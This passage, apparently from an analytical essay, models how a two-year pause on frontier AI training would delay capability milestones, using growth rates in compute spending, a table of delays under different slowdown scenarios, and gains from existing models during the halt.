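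Spending growth will probably slow because, as Epoch AI argues, larger projects have longer lead times, so investors have to wait longer to see whether the last expansion paid off. OpenAI's stock of compute, worth over $15 billion when Epoch AI made the estimate, had been growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times would move the date to about 2035. That implies average growth of about 1.6-fold a year, or a little over half the old rate in orders of magnitude. The size of the effect is uncertain. Epoch AI mostly assumes an extra year of lead time per tenfold increase in compute, but in its caveats it estimates eight months and allows that it could be four.

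Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies to raise their capital spending by 106 percent in 2026 and 60 percent in 2027. The leading labs' compute cannot grow faster than the industry's indefinitely. If OpenAI and Anthropic together began with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadrupled it every year while the world's total tripled, they would hold about 80 percent within five years. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would then require the world's spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion.

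The effect of such a slowdown on the delay depends on what the pause froze and what causes the slowdown. The next table gives calculated delays, in years, for the two-year pause and a milestone that would have been five years away at the old growth rates, or somewhat further at the new ones. Spending growth halves from 0.40 to 0.20 orders of magnitude a year, at different points.

| When spending growth halves | Only spending frozen | Only algorithms frozen |
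|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| On the date the pause ends, whatever developers have done | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Once spending has grown 6.3-fold from its starting level | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Before the pause begins | 0.5 | 1.1 |

A slowing baseline always lengthens the delay from an algorithm freeze, because developers take longer to make up the same lost research. It doesn't necessarily lengthen the delay from a spending freeze. If spending growth had already halved before the pause, the freeze removes less growth. And if spending slows because projects have become so large, the paused lab reaches that slowdown later and regains some of the lost ground while an unpaused lab would have been waiting for power plants.

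The delay from a spending freeze grows only if spending growth slows on the same date with or without the pause. That could happen if other buyers took the spare chips during the pause, or if the wider economy could no longer support such rapid growth in investment.

### Gains that need no new frontier model

During a halt to frontier training, developers could still get better results from existing models by using better tools and more computation per task. If the law allowed it, they could also use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

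Let these gains raise capability by e orders of magnitude a year during the halt. A near milestone can then arrive before the halt ends, at

t = u × g / e

provided that this comes before δ. *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* assumes that its pause slows AI progress fivefold, which corresponds to an e of 0.2 in the example. Existing systems would then gain 0.4 orders of magnitude in two years. A capability due three months into the halt would arrive after 15 months, so it would be one year late instead of 1.75.

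The dates of most other milestones would hardly change. If developers jump to the full accumulated level when the halt ends, the earlier gains don't affect when they reach any milestone more than 0.4 orders of magnitude away. If catch-up is limited, developers start 0.4 orders of magnitude higher, which shortens the delay by 0.2 years when r is 2 and by 0.1 years when r is 4, as long as the gains carry over to the next model. With no catch-up, the delay is 0.4 years shorter.

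The fivefold slowdown is an assumption, and e may not stay constant, because gains may come quickly in the first months of a halt and then fade. These gains could also raise f, because companies have a reason to keep buying chips if customers get more use from existing models.
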